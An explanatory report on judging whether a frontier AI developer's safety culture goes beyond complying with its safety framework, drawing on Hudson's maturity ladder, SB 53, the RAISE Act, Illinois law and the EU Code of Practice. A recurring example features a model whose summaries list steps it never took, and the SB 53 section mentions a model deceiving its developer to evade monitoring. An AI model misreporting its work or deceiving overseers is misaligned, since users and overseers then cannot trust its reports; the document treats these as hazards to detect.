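# Judging whether a frontier AI developer's safety culture goes beyond compliance with its safety framework

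## The stages of safety culture and where safety frameworks fit

Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization handles hazards when no rule settles what to do. The idea developed in nuclear power, offshore oil and other industries where a single failure can kill many people. Researchers now apply it to frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists safety culture among the things that outside auditors should periodically assess in depth.

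Most of the leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards that follow. An outsider can often check, at least roughly, whether a company keeps to its framework. It is harder to tell whether the company would notice and act on a hazard that the framework leaves out. That depends on its culture. Safety researchers in older industries have built a scale for describing the difference between following the rules and dealing with hazards the rules don't cover.

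### From Chernobyl to a five-stage ladder

The term "safety culture" dates from a 1986 report on the Chernobyl reactor accident by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The term spread faster than agreement about its meaning. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes" in organizations and individuals which ensures that nuclear safety issues get, as an overriding priority, the attention they deserve. The group considered good practices essential but "not sufficient if applied mechanically". It expected every organization that read its description to reply that it already worked that way. Because attitudes can't be observed directly, the group proposed to judge them by their tangible effects.

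Researchers rank safety cultures from worse to better with a maturity ladder, a model that places organizations on successive stages. The sociologist Ron Westrum devised the first version in 1988. It sorted organizations into three types by how they handle information, especially unwelcome information. Hudson's *Safety Management and Safety Culture* reproduces the scheme. People in a pathological organization hide information and "shoot" the messenger, those in a bureaucratic one tolerate the messenger but may ignore the message, and those in a generative one seek information and train people to bring it.

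In 1997, the psychologist James Reason described the top of the scale more fully. In his account, people in a real safety culture report their own errors and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) and trust that they won't be punished for honest reports, though there is still a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Managers know the actual state of the system, authority can shift away from the usual hierarchy, and the organization is willing to make large reforms when the evidence warrants them.

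Patrick Hudson, a psychologist at Leiden University who worked closely with Shell, and his colleagues combined these strands. They drew on their work in oil and gas to add two stages, reactive and proactive, on either side of Westrum's middle type, "bureaucratic". They renamed the middle type "calculative", partly because people accept that label more readily and partly because organizations at this stage justify safety by calculation, using risk assessments and cost-benefit analyses. The five stages, from lowest to highest, are pathological, reactive, calculative, proactive and generative. *A framework for understanding the development of organisational safety culture* (Parker, Lawrie and Hudson, 2006) presented this line of work in the journal *Safety Science*.

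### One report at five stages

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer is running a routine test of a new model's hacking ability ten days before release. The score is well below the level that would worry anyone. While reading the logs, the engineer notices that in several runs the model's closing summary lists steps it never took. No company rule covers this, but the engineer writes it up and sends it to a manager. The five responses to this case follow Hudson's mottoes for the stages and the longer descriptions Hudson wrote for oil and gas companies in *Safety Culture*, a 1999 conference paper.

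A pathological company's motto is "who cares as long as we're not caught". The manager responds to the engineer's report by asking who else has seen the logs. The company collects only the data the law requires, so it has nowhere to record the report, and the engineer learns that sending it was a mistake.

People at a reactive company sincerely believe that safety is important, and they "do a lot every time we have an accident". There has been no accident, so they have not acted on the report. If a customer later loses data because the released model listed a backup it never made, the company quickly looks for the person who missed the warning and writes a rule against that particular fault.

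The motto of the calculative stage is "We have systems in place to manage all hazards." At this stage, the report enters a tracking system. A reviewer compares it with the release criteria, finds that the hacking score is under the limit and that no criterion mentions false summaries, and closes the ticket. The monthly chart shows one fewer open safety issue. Nobody has hidden anything or punished anyone, and the model ships on the planned day. This closely fits Hudson's description of the stage, in which organizations produce plenty of graphs and statistics without follow-up, staff report failures upward but get little feedback, and nobody challenges the targets.

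At a proactive company, where "we work on the problems that we still find", people treat the lack of a criterion as a reason to look further. A manager who can move the release date meets the engineer. The team reruns the test and checks whether earlier models did the same. Someone asks which of the company's other safety tests rely on a model's own summary of its work. The engineer learns the outcome, and the people who run the tests rewrite the procedure. The company is an uncomfortable place to work because, as Hudson notes, safety now takes priority over production and the two goals then conflict.

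The motto of the generative stage is "safety is how we do business round here". At a company like this, the engineer might not need to write a special report, because the team that builds the model checks logs for this sort of thing as part of its job and tells the other teams the same afternoon. Hudson describes the mood as chronic unease, in which a long run of clean results makes people more suspicious of what may come next.

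### The line between calculative and proactive

A developer that publishes a framework, tests its models against it and reports the results has at least the outward form of the calculative stage. It is usually unclear whether the developer has gone further. Hudson considers the end of this stage the most important boundary. He argues that "safety culture" describes formal and rather superficial structures up to and including the calculative stage, and that an organization has a culture of safety in the full sense only after passing it.

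Calculative and proactive organizations differ partly in who looks for hazards. In a calculative organization, managers impose safety from above and specialists collect the numbers. In a proactive one, managers go out and ask, and the people closest to the work find many of the hazards and rewrite many of the procedures. Proactive managers also seek out bad news and tell the person who brought it what they did about it, whereas calculative managers accept and file it but may do nothing. The two kinds of organization differ most when no rule applies. A calculative organization assumes it may carry on, while a proactive one assumes that nobody has thought about the problem yet.

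An episode from Hudson's time with Shell shows how the calculative attitude can seem reasonable to people who hold it. The company was designing a four-step method for managing hazards: identify them, assess them, control them, and plan how to recover when the controls fail. Some of the people involved argued that the recovery step was unnecessary because adequate management would keep the controls from failing. They cared about safety and had built a good system, but they trusted it too much. Hudson opposed their argument at the time as a dangerous philosophy and later came to see it as a mark of, at best, a calculative culture.

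Hudson thinks an organisation cannot jump from reactive to proactive, because a proactive culture includes the systems typical of the calculative stage. A proactive developer therefore still runs its scheduled tests, applies its release criteria and keeps its records. On this model, a company that ignores its own framework and says it relies on good judgement has not yet reached the calculative stage.

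Hudson's account makes it hard for outsiders to tell progress from decline. Hudson writes that the last steps up the ladder often involve dropping specialized safety staff and extensive management systems, because by then everyone does the work. Hudson also writes that organizations slide back when success persuades managers that the problem has gone away and they drop processes that were working. If a developer dissolves a safety team and spreads its members across the company, that fact alone is consistent with both. Statements of values do not help much either, because in Hudson's view nearly all organizations above the pathological stage hold similar values and differ in what people believe and do.

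### What a safety framework is

The evaluation group METR introduced the concept of safety frameworks in 2023, and companies began publishing them voluntarily that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A California law now requires large developers to have one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published frameworks.

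Most frameworks work through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as of December 2025, has two such levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the first, called High, if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI tests for this, and the threshold triggers nothing if the model falls short. If the model reaches High, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and must apply suitable security controls while developing it. A model reaches the higher level, Critical, if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process of making one without human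 intervention. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Other frameworks follow the same pattern with different wording. METR counts nine of the twelve that set conditions for halting deployment and eight that set conditions for halting development. The threats they cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. They differ on other threats. For example, Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation, while METR's summary of the Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks shows no such category. An engineer who noticed signs of manipulation would thus have had a procedure to follow at Google DeepMind but not at the other two companies.

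### How a company can keep every commitment and remain calculative

In the example of the engineer who found the false summaries, suppose the company's framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The company tested the model on schedule for all three, every score fell below its threshold, and the published report gave the results accurately. The release broke no commitment, but the model still produced false summaries. The framework did not prevent this because it covered capabilities such as hacking, not the problem the engineer had found.

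A longer framework would help only up to a point. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, observe that nobody can anticipate every scenario in which AI could cause harm, or every capability that would make those scenarios possible. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw a more general objection from the study of disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Tests of a model examine one component, but interactions between parts and people can cause accidents even when every component meets its specification. Passing every test is therefore necessary for safety but not sufficient. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that risk also comes from a company's hardware and governance practices, and that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

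Kroll and colleagues also warn that people can carry out risk management activities as an end in themselves. Thresholds make this easy, because once staff know which number decides a release, they can focus on getting it below the threshold and forget the question it was meant to help answer.

Following a safety framework takes judgement as well as procedure. All twelve frameworks provide for their own revision, and seven include an intention to test in ways that bring out a model's full capabilities, which takes curiosity to do well. But a written requirement doesn't ensure good judgement, since a company can satisfy a revision clause with an annual meeting that changes little. Frameworks are also narrow by design, and most concentrate on severe harm. Shell's register of hazards was broader, including gas leaks, building fires and hippopotamus attacks, and staff could add to it whenever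 they found something new.

A clean record of compliance therefore doesn't show which of the two stages a company is at, because a proactive company would have one too. A record of broken commitments is more informative because it casts doubt on whether the company is at either stage.

### A borrowed model, and a company with several cultures

The ladder describes patterns that researchers saw in oil companies and airlines. Whether a company's stage predicts its accidents is a separate question. Hudson reports that the detailed table of stages reliably distinguished oil and gas organizations from one another, but it may not do so for AI developers.

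Oil companies could climb from reactive to calculative by learning from accidents, but AI developers have few or no accidents to learn from for the worst harms that frameworks address. Waiting for one is also a much worse plan than it was in oil. Shell graded the likelihood of a hazard by experience, from "never heard of in industry" up to several times a year at one site. An attack with a biological weapon built with AI help would go in the lowest column, where Shell's grid rates even an event with multiple deaths as a medium risk.

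Different parts of an organization can also be at different stages. *Beyond Compliance*, a National Academies study of offshore oil and gas, points out that exploration and production staff in one company may approach risk differently, and that a rig's culture may depend more on its workers and the contractor that owns it than on the oil company that hired them. At an AI developer, the group that tests for biological risk could be proactive while the group that ships consumer products is calculative, and a single verdict on the company would be wrong about one of them. The same study finds that people higher in the hierarchy view safety culture more favorably, because bad news does not readily reach them. Outsiders rely mostly on executives' statements and official publications, so even sincere accounts are likely to flatter the company.

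## Setting aside what law and the company's own framework require

Much of what a frontier developer does for safety is now compulsory, whatever the company's culture, so an outsider who sees this work learns little about whether the company has passed the calculative stage. An assessment should therefore start by listing the company's duties, because only conduct beyond those duties can show a proactive culture.

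Some duties come from law and others from the company's own safety framework. As of December 2026, California's SB 53 is in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. Developers that offer their models in Europe also fall under the EU's AI Act, and many of the details of how to comply are in a Code of Practice that companies can sign.

### California's SB 53

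Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

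A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment and the risks of using its models internally. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do this in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

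Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. It covers death or injury that results from unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or from loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The only kind of incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to bring out that behavior. Developers therefore don't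 have to report most near misses to California, or the theft of a model's weights if nobody is hurt.

The public doesn't see these incident reports because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce a yearly summary of anonymized and aggregated information. A company that publishes its own account of an incident therefore goes beyond what the act requires.

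The act also protects employees who raise concerns. A large developer must run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send whoever made a report a monthly update on the investigation, and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter. Frontier developers may not use contracts to stop covered employees from disclosing a danger to the authorities or a responsible manager, and they may not punish an employee for raising a concern. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure.

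These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only concerns about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The engineer who noticed a model listing steps it never took would probably be covered, since testing a model's hacking ability is part of assessing such risks. But the concern probably wouldn't qualify, so the company would owe the engineer no monthly update. It would also have no incident to report.

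### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Its text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, closely follows California's law on frameworks and uses the same definition of a critical safety incident. It sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours after a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Earlier drafts included outside audits and whistleblower protections, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act has neither.

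Illinois went further by passing what Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of the largest developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the requirement to report incidents within 72 hours and staff protections much like California's take effect on January 1, 2027. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and payment can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

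These audits will mostly examine what a calculative organization does well. As NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, they check whether companies comply with their own standards. One clause comes closer to culture by requiring the auditor to assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has empowered the senior people responsible for them. California had also planned audits, starting in 2030, but amendments removed them from SB 53, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Until 2028, then, a developer that pays for an outside audit of its compliance goes beyond what any of the three states requires.

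The list could change at short notice. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of December 11, 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. An assessor should check which laws were in force when the conduct took place, because conduct that a law required becomes voluntary if a court suspends the duty.

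### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025. The European Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers may show that they comply by following the Code of Practice or in another way. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter call the Code a voluntary tool for meeting obligations under the act. The European Commission (2025) lists the signatories on its page about the Code.

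A signatory uses the Code to show that it meets a binding law, so the Code's commitments belong on the list of duties. An assessor can give the company some credit for choosing to sign, but should not give it more credit for each commitment in the Code.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires more than the states do on incidents. A signatory has two days to send the EU's AI Office a first report if its model led to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Theft of a model's weights counts as a breach even if it injures nobody. A signatory has no separate duty to report near misses, but it must consider them when it identifies risks, and a near miss can oblige it to reassess its framework.

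The Code also covers launch decisions. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under its own criteria, with a safety margin. It must also let qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company searched for evaluators and found none.

The Code also requires some of the searching that Hudson associates with the proactive stage. Every signatory must assess four risks, even if its own framework omits them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also follow a structured process for finding other risks and run open-ended tests to discover unexpected behavior. The Code arguably covers the engineer's discovery too, because it lists unreliable performance and a tendency to produce misinformation among the possible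 sources of serious risk. A signatory that closed the ticket because no release criterion mentioned false summaries could have trouble defending that decision. But a calculative company could still meet the duty to search by holding a scheduled session that finds nothing.

The Code also becomes stricter as the field advances. Signatories' model evaluations must be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what developers accept as best practice. The first company to build a better test may therefore exceed its duties, but a company that adopts the same test two years later may only be meeting them.

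### Measure 8.3 and the indicators of a healthy risk culture

One part of the Code deals with culture directly. Under Measure 8.3, signatories will "promote a healthy risk culture" and take appropriate measures so that the people responsible for serious risks approach them in a reasoned and balanced way. Samwald and colleagues then give seven examples of indicators:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's framework clearly to staff.
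- Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about risk.
- The people who assess risk have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
- Staff actively use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
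- The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities well-founded information about serious risks from its models.

These are only examples, and the Code joins them with "and/or", so a signatory that runs no survey has not broken Measure 8.3 for that reason alone. Completing the list does not guarantee that a company has met the measure, either. By contrast, the Code presumes that a company has fulfilled Measure 8.1, on assigning responsibilities, if it meets a set of stated conditions.

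In practice, though, compliance staff given a vague duty and a list of concrete examples are likely to work through the list. They can also find risk culture covered in other documents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written from the perspective of a hypothetical developer, has a heading on promoting a healthy risk culture. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which rates AI companies on safety, quotes Measure 8.3 under the heading "Culture" in its indicator on risk governance.

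Once an indicator is on such a list, it becomes weaker evidence. Suppose three of ten developers surveyed their staff before the Code existed, because their managers wanted to know the answers. An outsider who found a survey could tell that the company was one of those three. If all ten then sign the Code and the other seven start surveys, a survey no longer distinguishes the original three, even though nothing about them has changed. The lack of a survey becomes more informative, because it now means that a company skipped something the Code suggested.

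Some of the indicators lose more of their value as evidence than others. A yearly email about the whistleblower policy takes almost no effort, so any signatory can send one. Survey results are harder to produce on demand, but managers can choose mild questions, and staff who expect a regulator to see the results may answer in the company's favor. Only someone with access to the files can tell whether a company acted on reports appropriately. A proven case of retaliation counts heavily against a company, but a lack of known cases is only weak evidence in its favor, since it could mean that nobody dared to complain.

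An outsider can still learn something from details that the list does not mention and Measure 8.3 does not require. For example, a company could publish the wording of its survey questions, the response rate and the results that embarrassed it, or describe a decision it changed because staff objected.

None of this makes the measure a mistake, since a channel that exists only because of the Code may still carry an important warning. The Code may well improve companies' safety cultures and also make the better ones harder to identify.

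### Promises a company can rewrite

A developer also sets itself duties in its framework. SB 53 now makes these legally binding for large developers, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It still makes sense to list them separately from duties set by statute, because a company can change them by rewriting its framework.

Revising a safety framework changes which of the company's acts look voluntary. Suppose that in January a company's framework promises a public account of every serious near miss. The company deletes the promise in March and publishes one such account in May. Publishing it goes beyond what the March version requires, but the January version had promised it.

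The safest approach is to use the strictest version of the framework the company has published and to keep deleted promises on the list of requirements. An assessor can still give the company credit for making a promise voluntarily, as of the date it was made, if the company went on to keep it. Otherwise the approach could be unfair to a company that promised a great deal early on, because a competitor that promised nothing would get credit for the same act. An assessor should also read the company's justification before treating a deletion as a retreat, because companies can have good reasons to revise, such as a threshold that turned out to be impossible to measure.

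The law makes changes to a framework easier to trace but leaves gaps. SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a changed framework and the reasons for the change, so the explanation may come after a launch that the change allowed. The Code requires a changelog with every update, but the full document goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. Assessors should keep dated copies of each framework and compare them line by line, starting with any pledge to pause, which is likely to be the most expensive to keep.

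SB 53 may also lead companies to promise less. Because each broken promise could bring a fine, a company's lawyers have a reason to remove promises from its framework, even if the company intends to keep doing the work. A framework with fewer promises published after January 2026 may therefore reflect legal caution more than a weaker safety culture.

### Classifying eight acts

The table applies this sorting, as of December 2026, to a large US developer that has signed the Code. Its framework, like most of the frameworks METR compared, sets conditions for halting deployment. "Required by law" includes duties the developer took on by signing the Code.

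| Act | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous hotline for staff who handle catastrophic risk | Required by law | SB 53 requires it, with monthly updates. |
| Confidential report of a critical safety incident within 15 days | Required by law | SB 53 sets this deadline, and the Code sets shorter ones for some events. |
| Published report on an incident or near miss | Neither | The laws require only confidential reports to authorities. |
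| Outside testing of a new model | Required by law | The Code requires it, with two exceptions. |
| Yearly outside audit of compliance with the framework | Neither | Illinois will require it from January 1, 2028. |
| Launch postponed because a model crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready | Promised in the framework | The company wrote this rule, and SB 53 and the Code hold it to the rule. |
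| Launch postponed although the model met every criterion | Neither | No law or promise called for the delay. |
| Anonymous staff survey about raising concerns | Required by law, in effect | The Code requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and lists surveys as an example. |

Only three of the eight acts are left, and small differences in the facts can change an act's category. A hotline open to all staff and contractors for any safety concern would go beyond SB 53. A postponed launch could belong in either of two rows, depending on test results the company may not have published.

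An assessor should discount an act from the day a law requiring it is signed, even if the duty begins later. An audit that a developer commissioned in early 2026 was voluntary, but one that it commissions now may be preparation for the Illinois law, which the governor has already signed.

### When other companies fall short

Setting aside the conduct that law and the company's framework require may seem to discard good evidence. If some companies publish late or not at all, a company that meets every duty in full and on time stands out.

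Compliance varies. California's lawmakers found in SB 53 that not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute could find no public safety framework at three of the companies it rated. Both findings predate the law taking effect, but the law doesn't guarantee compliance. Its maximum penalty for a violation is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties, and a much smaller share for the largest.

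So full and prompt compliance helps to distinguish calculative companies from reactive ones, which are lower on the maturity ladder, but not from proactive ones, which are higher and also comply.

The way a company complies can also show whether its safety culture goes beyond compliance. The laws leave a good deal to the company's discretion, such as how much to put in a summary or whether to report an event that may not meet the definition of an incident. A company that repeatedly chooses the fuller option, at some disadvantage to itself, is doing more than the law requires in the areas it covers. Developers that published safety frameworks in 2023, before these laws existed, also went beyond their legal duties.

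Outsiders can check published frameworks and system cards, but they can't see whether an incident report arrived on the second day or the fifteenth, or whether an employee received a monthly update. The Illinois audits should help from 2028, because auditors must describe any material departures from the framework and transparency rules. Until then, outsiders largely have to take a company's word that it complies fully and promptly, although SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks.

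## Testing whether a voluntary act is evidence of culture

After an assessor excludes everything that law or the company's own framework required, a few voluntary acts usually remain, such as publishing an account of a near miss or postponing a launch although the model met every criterion. But a developer may postpone a launch because it is short of chips, or publish an account of a near miss because a journalist already has the story. A voluntary act is evidence of a proactive culture only if a proactive company was more likely to do it than a company that merely follows its procedures.

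### Four questions for any voluntary act

An assessor can ask four things about each act:

- What did it cost the company?
- Would a company with a poor safety culture have done it too?
- Did it come before outside pressure?
- Has the company done it repeatedly?

A voluntary act that any company could easily perform is weak evidence of culture. A costly signal is an act that is informative because an organization without the quality in question would lose too much by imitating it. The amount of money spent is often a bad guide to how informative an act is. Suppose two developers, one with a good culture and one with a poor one, each give $20 million to university safety research. They lose the same sum and gain the same publicity, so the gift does not tell them apart. Now suppose a developer invites outside researchers to interview any employee in private and publish what they hear. The invitation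 costs almost nothing in cash, but it is a better signal than the gift because a company that has been burying complaints risks a scandal, while one whose staff trust their managers risks only some embarrassment.

An assessor should also check that the company really paid the price. Postponing a model that was not ready to sell costs very little.

The central question is whether a company with a poor culture would have done the same, and the other three mostly help to answer it. One way to test this is to write down the best commercial explanation for the act and ask how many companies would have acted on that alone. Recruitment is often a plausible explanation. Kroll and colleagues point out that leading AI experts can choose where to work, and do move when they come to see a company as serious or unserious about safety. A reputation for caution is therefore commercially valuable to a developer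 whatever its culture.

Timing separates proactive companies from reactive ones, because proactive companies act before harm or outside pressure. Pressure includes lawsuits, press inquiries, a bill close to passing, and a rival having just done the same thing. Outsiders can't see some of this pressure, so when an act appears to be early, an assessor should treat that conclusion as provisional until the surrounding events are known. An act that follows pressure can still be some evidence of culture if the company went well beyond what anyone had demanded.

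Repetition strengthens the evidence of culture because a single act may depend on one stubborn manager or one quiet quarter. Repetition is most informative when conditions change. A developer that postpones a launch while it leads the field, and again two years later when it is behind, gives stronger evidence than a developer that postpones twice while comfortably ahead. Repeating an easy act adds little, however often the company does it.

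### From the answers to a number

The likelihood ratio expresses how strongly an observation supports a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(act | company is proactive) ÷ P(act | company is not proactive)

Here "proactive" includes the generative stage above it, and "not proactive" covers the calculative stage and everything below. If 30 percent of proactive companies and 10 percent of the others would postpone a launch in a given situation, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means that the act is uninformative, even if almost all proactive companies do it. A ratio below 1 counts against the claim that the company is proactive.

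To use the ratio, an assessor starts with prior odds, meaning the odds before looking at the evidence, and multiplies them by the ratio for each observation. In an invented example, the assessor begins with odds of 1 to 4, or a 20 percent probability, that a developer called Fenwick is proactive. All the numbers in this example are assumed, and nobody has measured such ratios for AI companies. Fenwick postpones a launch, though no rule requires it to, and later publishes an account of a near miss. Finally, a former employee produces emails that make a credible case of retaliation for raising a concern. The assessor judges that such a case is four times as likely to surface at a company that is not proactive, which gives a ratio of 0.25.

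| Evidence | Assumed ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability that Fenwick is proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Unforced delay | 3 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Near-miss disclosure | 2 | 6 to 4 | 60% |
| Credible retaliation case | 0.25 | 1.5 to 4 | 27% |

The order of the rows doesn't affect the final figure, but multiplying the ratios is valid only if each observation adds something the earlier ones did not already imply. Suppose Fenwick postponed the launch because an engineer found the model listing steps it had never taken, and the near miss the company disclosed was this same discovery. Customers were asking why the model was late, and any company that had postponed for that reason would have had to tell them. The second row's ratio should then reflect how much more likely a proactive company was to publish the account, given that it had already postponed. If it was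 no more likely, the ratio for the disclosure is 1 instead of 2, and the final odds fall to 0.75 to 4, a probability of about 16 percent.

This is lower than the 20 percent the assessor started with. The same three observations count slightly in Fenwick's favor or slightly against it, depending on whether two of them had the same cause. In an intermediate case, where the account included an embarrassing detail that customers didn't need to know, the assessor might give the account a ratio of 1.3, and the result would be about 20 percent again.

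The starting odds matter just as much. With separate incidents, the three ratios multiply to 1.5. An assessor who began at even odds would finish at 60 percent, and one who began at 1 to 9 would finish at 14 percent. Publishing the ratios is therefore more useful than publishing the final probability, because readers who started with different odds can apply the ratios to their own.

Outsiders also see a selective record, because Fenwick decides whether to announce its good deeds and may have the lawyers to keep its bad ones quiet. The assessor should estimate how likely each kind of company was to produce that public record, which can differ from how likely it was to behave as the record shows.

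### Whether measures of culture predict safety

This effort is worthwhile only if culture is related to safety. Researchers in other industries have tested whether it is, mostly by surveying staff.

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) is one of the broadest tests. It used 2,876 survey responses from 63 sites, or 97 percent of US nuclear power plants. In the summer of 2010, randomly selected staff rated their agreement with statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". The researchers averaged 60 such items for each site and compared that average with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011. The measures included emergency reactor shutdowns, inspection findings and allegations made to the regulator.

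Sites with better scores tended to have fewer problems. The overall score had a statistically significant correlation with six of the 11 measures in the same year and seven in the next, but with only three in both years. For unplanned shutdowns, the correlation was −0.37 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Most of the significant correlations imply that culture scores accounted for between 7 and 21 percent of the variation among sites.

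Some parts of the survey were much more informative than others. Sites where staff reported a stronger questioning attitude drew fewer allegations in both years (correlations of −0.41 and −0.48). Items about personal responsibility, such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", were related to few of the measures because staff everywhere agreed with them, with an average of 6.54 out of 7. An AI company's declaration that safety is everyone's job is likely to be just as uninformative, since almost any company would say the same.

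Morrow and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot show that culture caused the results, because they surveyed staff only once. Frequent shutdowns may instead lower staff's opinion of their plant. The researchers also say they do not know whether the findings hold in other industries.

Other studies have found results of a similar size. Researchers often measure safety climate, which is how staff perceive safety at a given time, as a surface sign of the underlying culture. Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis found an average correlation between safety climate and involvement in accidents of 0.22 across 25 studies that looked back at past accidents, and 0.35 across six studies that measured climate first and accidents later. Morrow and colleagues, who report these figures, also describe a five-year study by Neal and Griffin in which employees' safety behavior predicted the next year's accident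 rate but climate did not. This is a modest reason for an assessor to put more weight on what people at a company do than on what they say they believe.

There is much less evidence for maturity ladders. In 2018, Goncalves Filho and Waterson, in *Maturity Models and Safety Culture*, reviewed 41 publications that developed or applied such models, 28 of which drew on Westrum's types. Of the 41, 33 were mainly about building a model. Only 11 checked reliability, for instance whether the items in a questionnaire gave consistent results, and 18 reported no check of either reliability or validity. Fourteen tested the content of their model, but these tests included asking employees whether it seemed to fit their workplace, which doesn't show whether the model predicts accidents.

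A later review found little improvement. *Safety culture maturity models in occupational safety and health* (Curti, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 newer studies, 12 of which developed a new model. Five of the 12 tested their model's reliability, and two validated their model.

It is also unclear whether organizations climb the stages in order. Goncalves Filho and Waterson warn that beliefs about safety can strengthen, fade or relapse over short periods, and that describing progress as steady tends to hide this. They quote the safety researcher Andrew Hale, who wrote in 2006 that "we know little or nothing" about whether companies can climb the scale at all. They also mention Stian Antonsen's study of a Norwegian oil and gas platform, in which a survey and a qualitative account gave dramatically different pictures of the same culture.

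So confidential surveys of large samples of staff have the best evidence behind them, but outsiders cannot run them at an AI developer. The ladder is still useful for describing how a company treats a hazard that no rule covers. But nobody yet knows how much being at the proactive stage reduces a company's chance of an accident.

### Texas City and the wrong indicator

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid escaped from a stack and formed a vapor cloud, which ignited. The explosion and fire killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) lists malfunctioning instruments among the causes and describes earlier incidents in which towers had overfilled.

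The safety measure BP watched most closely, its rate of personal injuries such as falls and cuts, was improving. That rate doesn't measure process safety, which means keeping flammable and toxic materials under control and depends on things like gauges, relief valves and maintenance. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), an 11-member group led by former secretary of state James Baker, examined both kinds of safety. Izundu reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal* that the panel concluded BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable at its US refineries.

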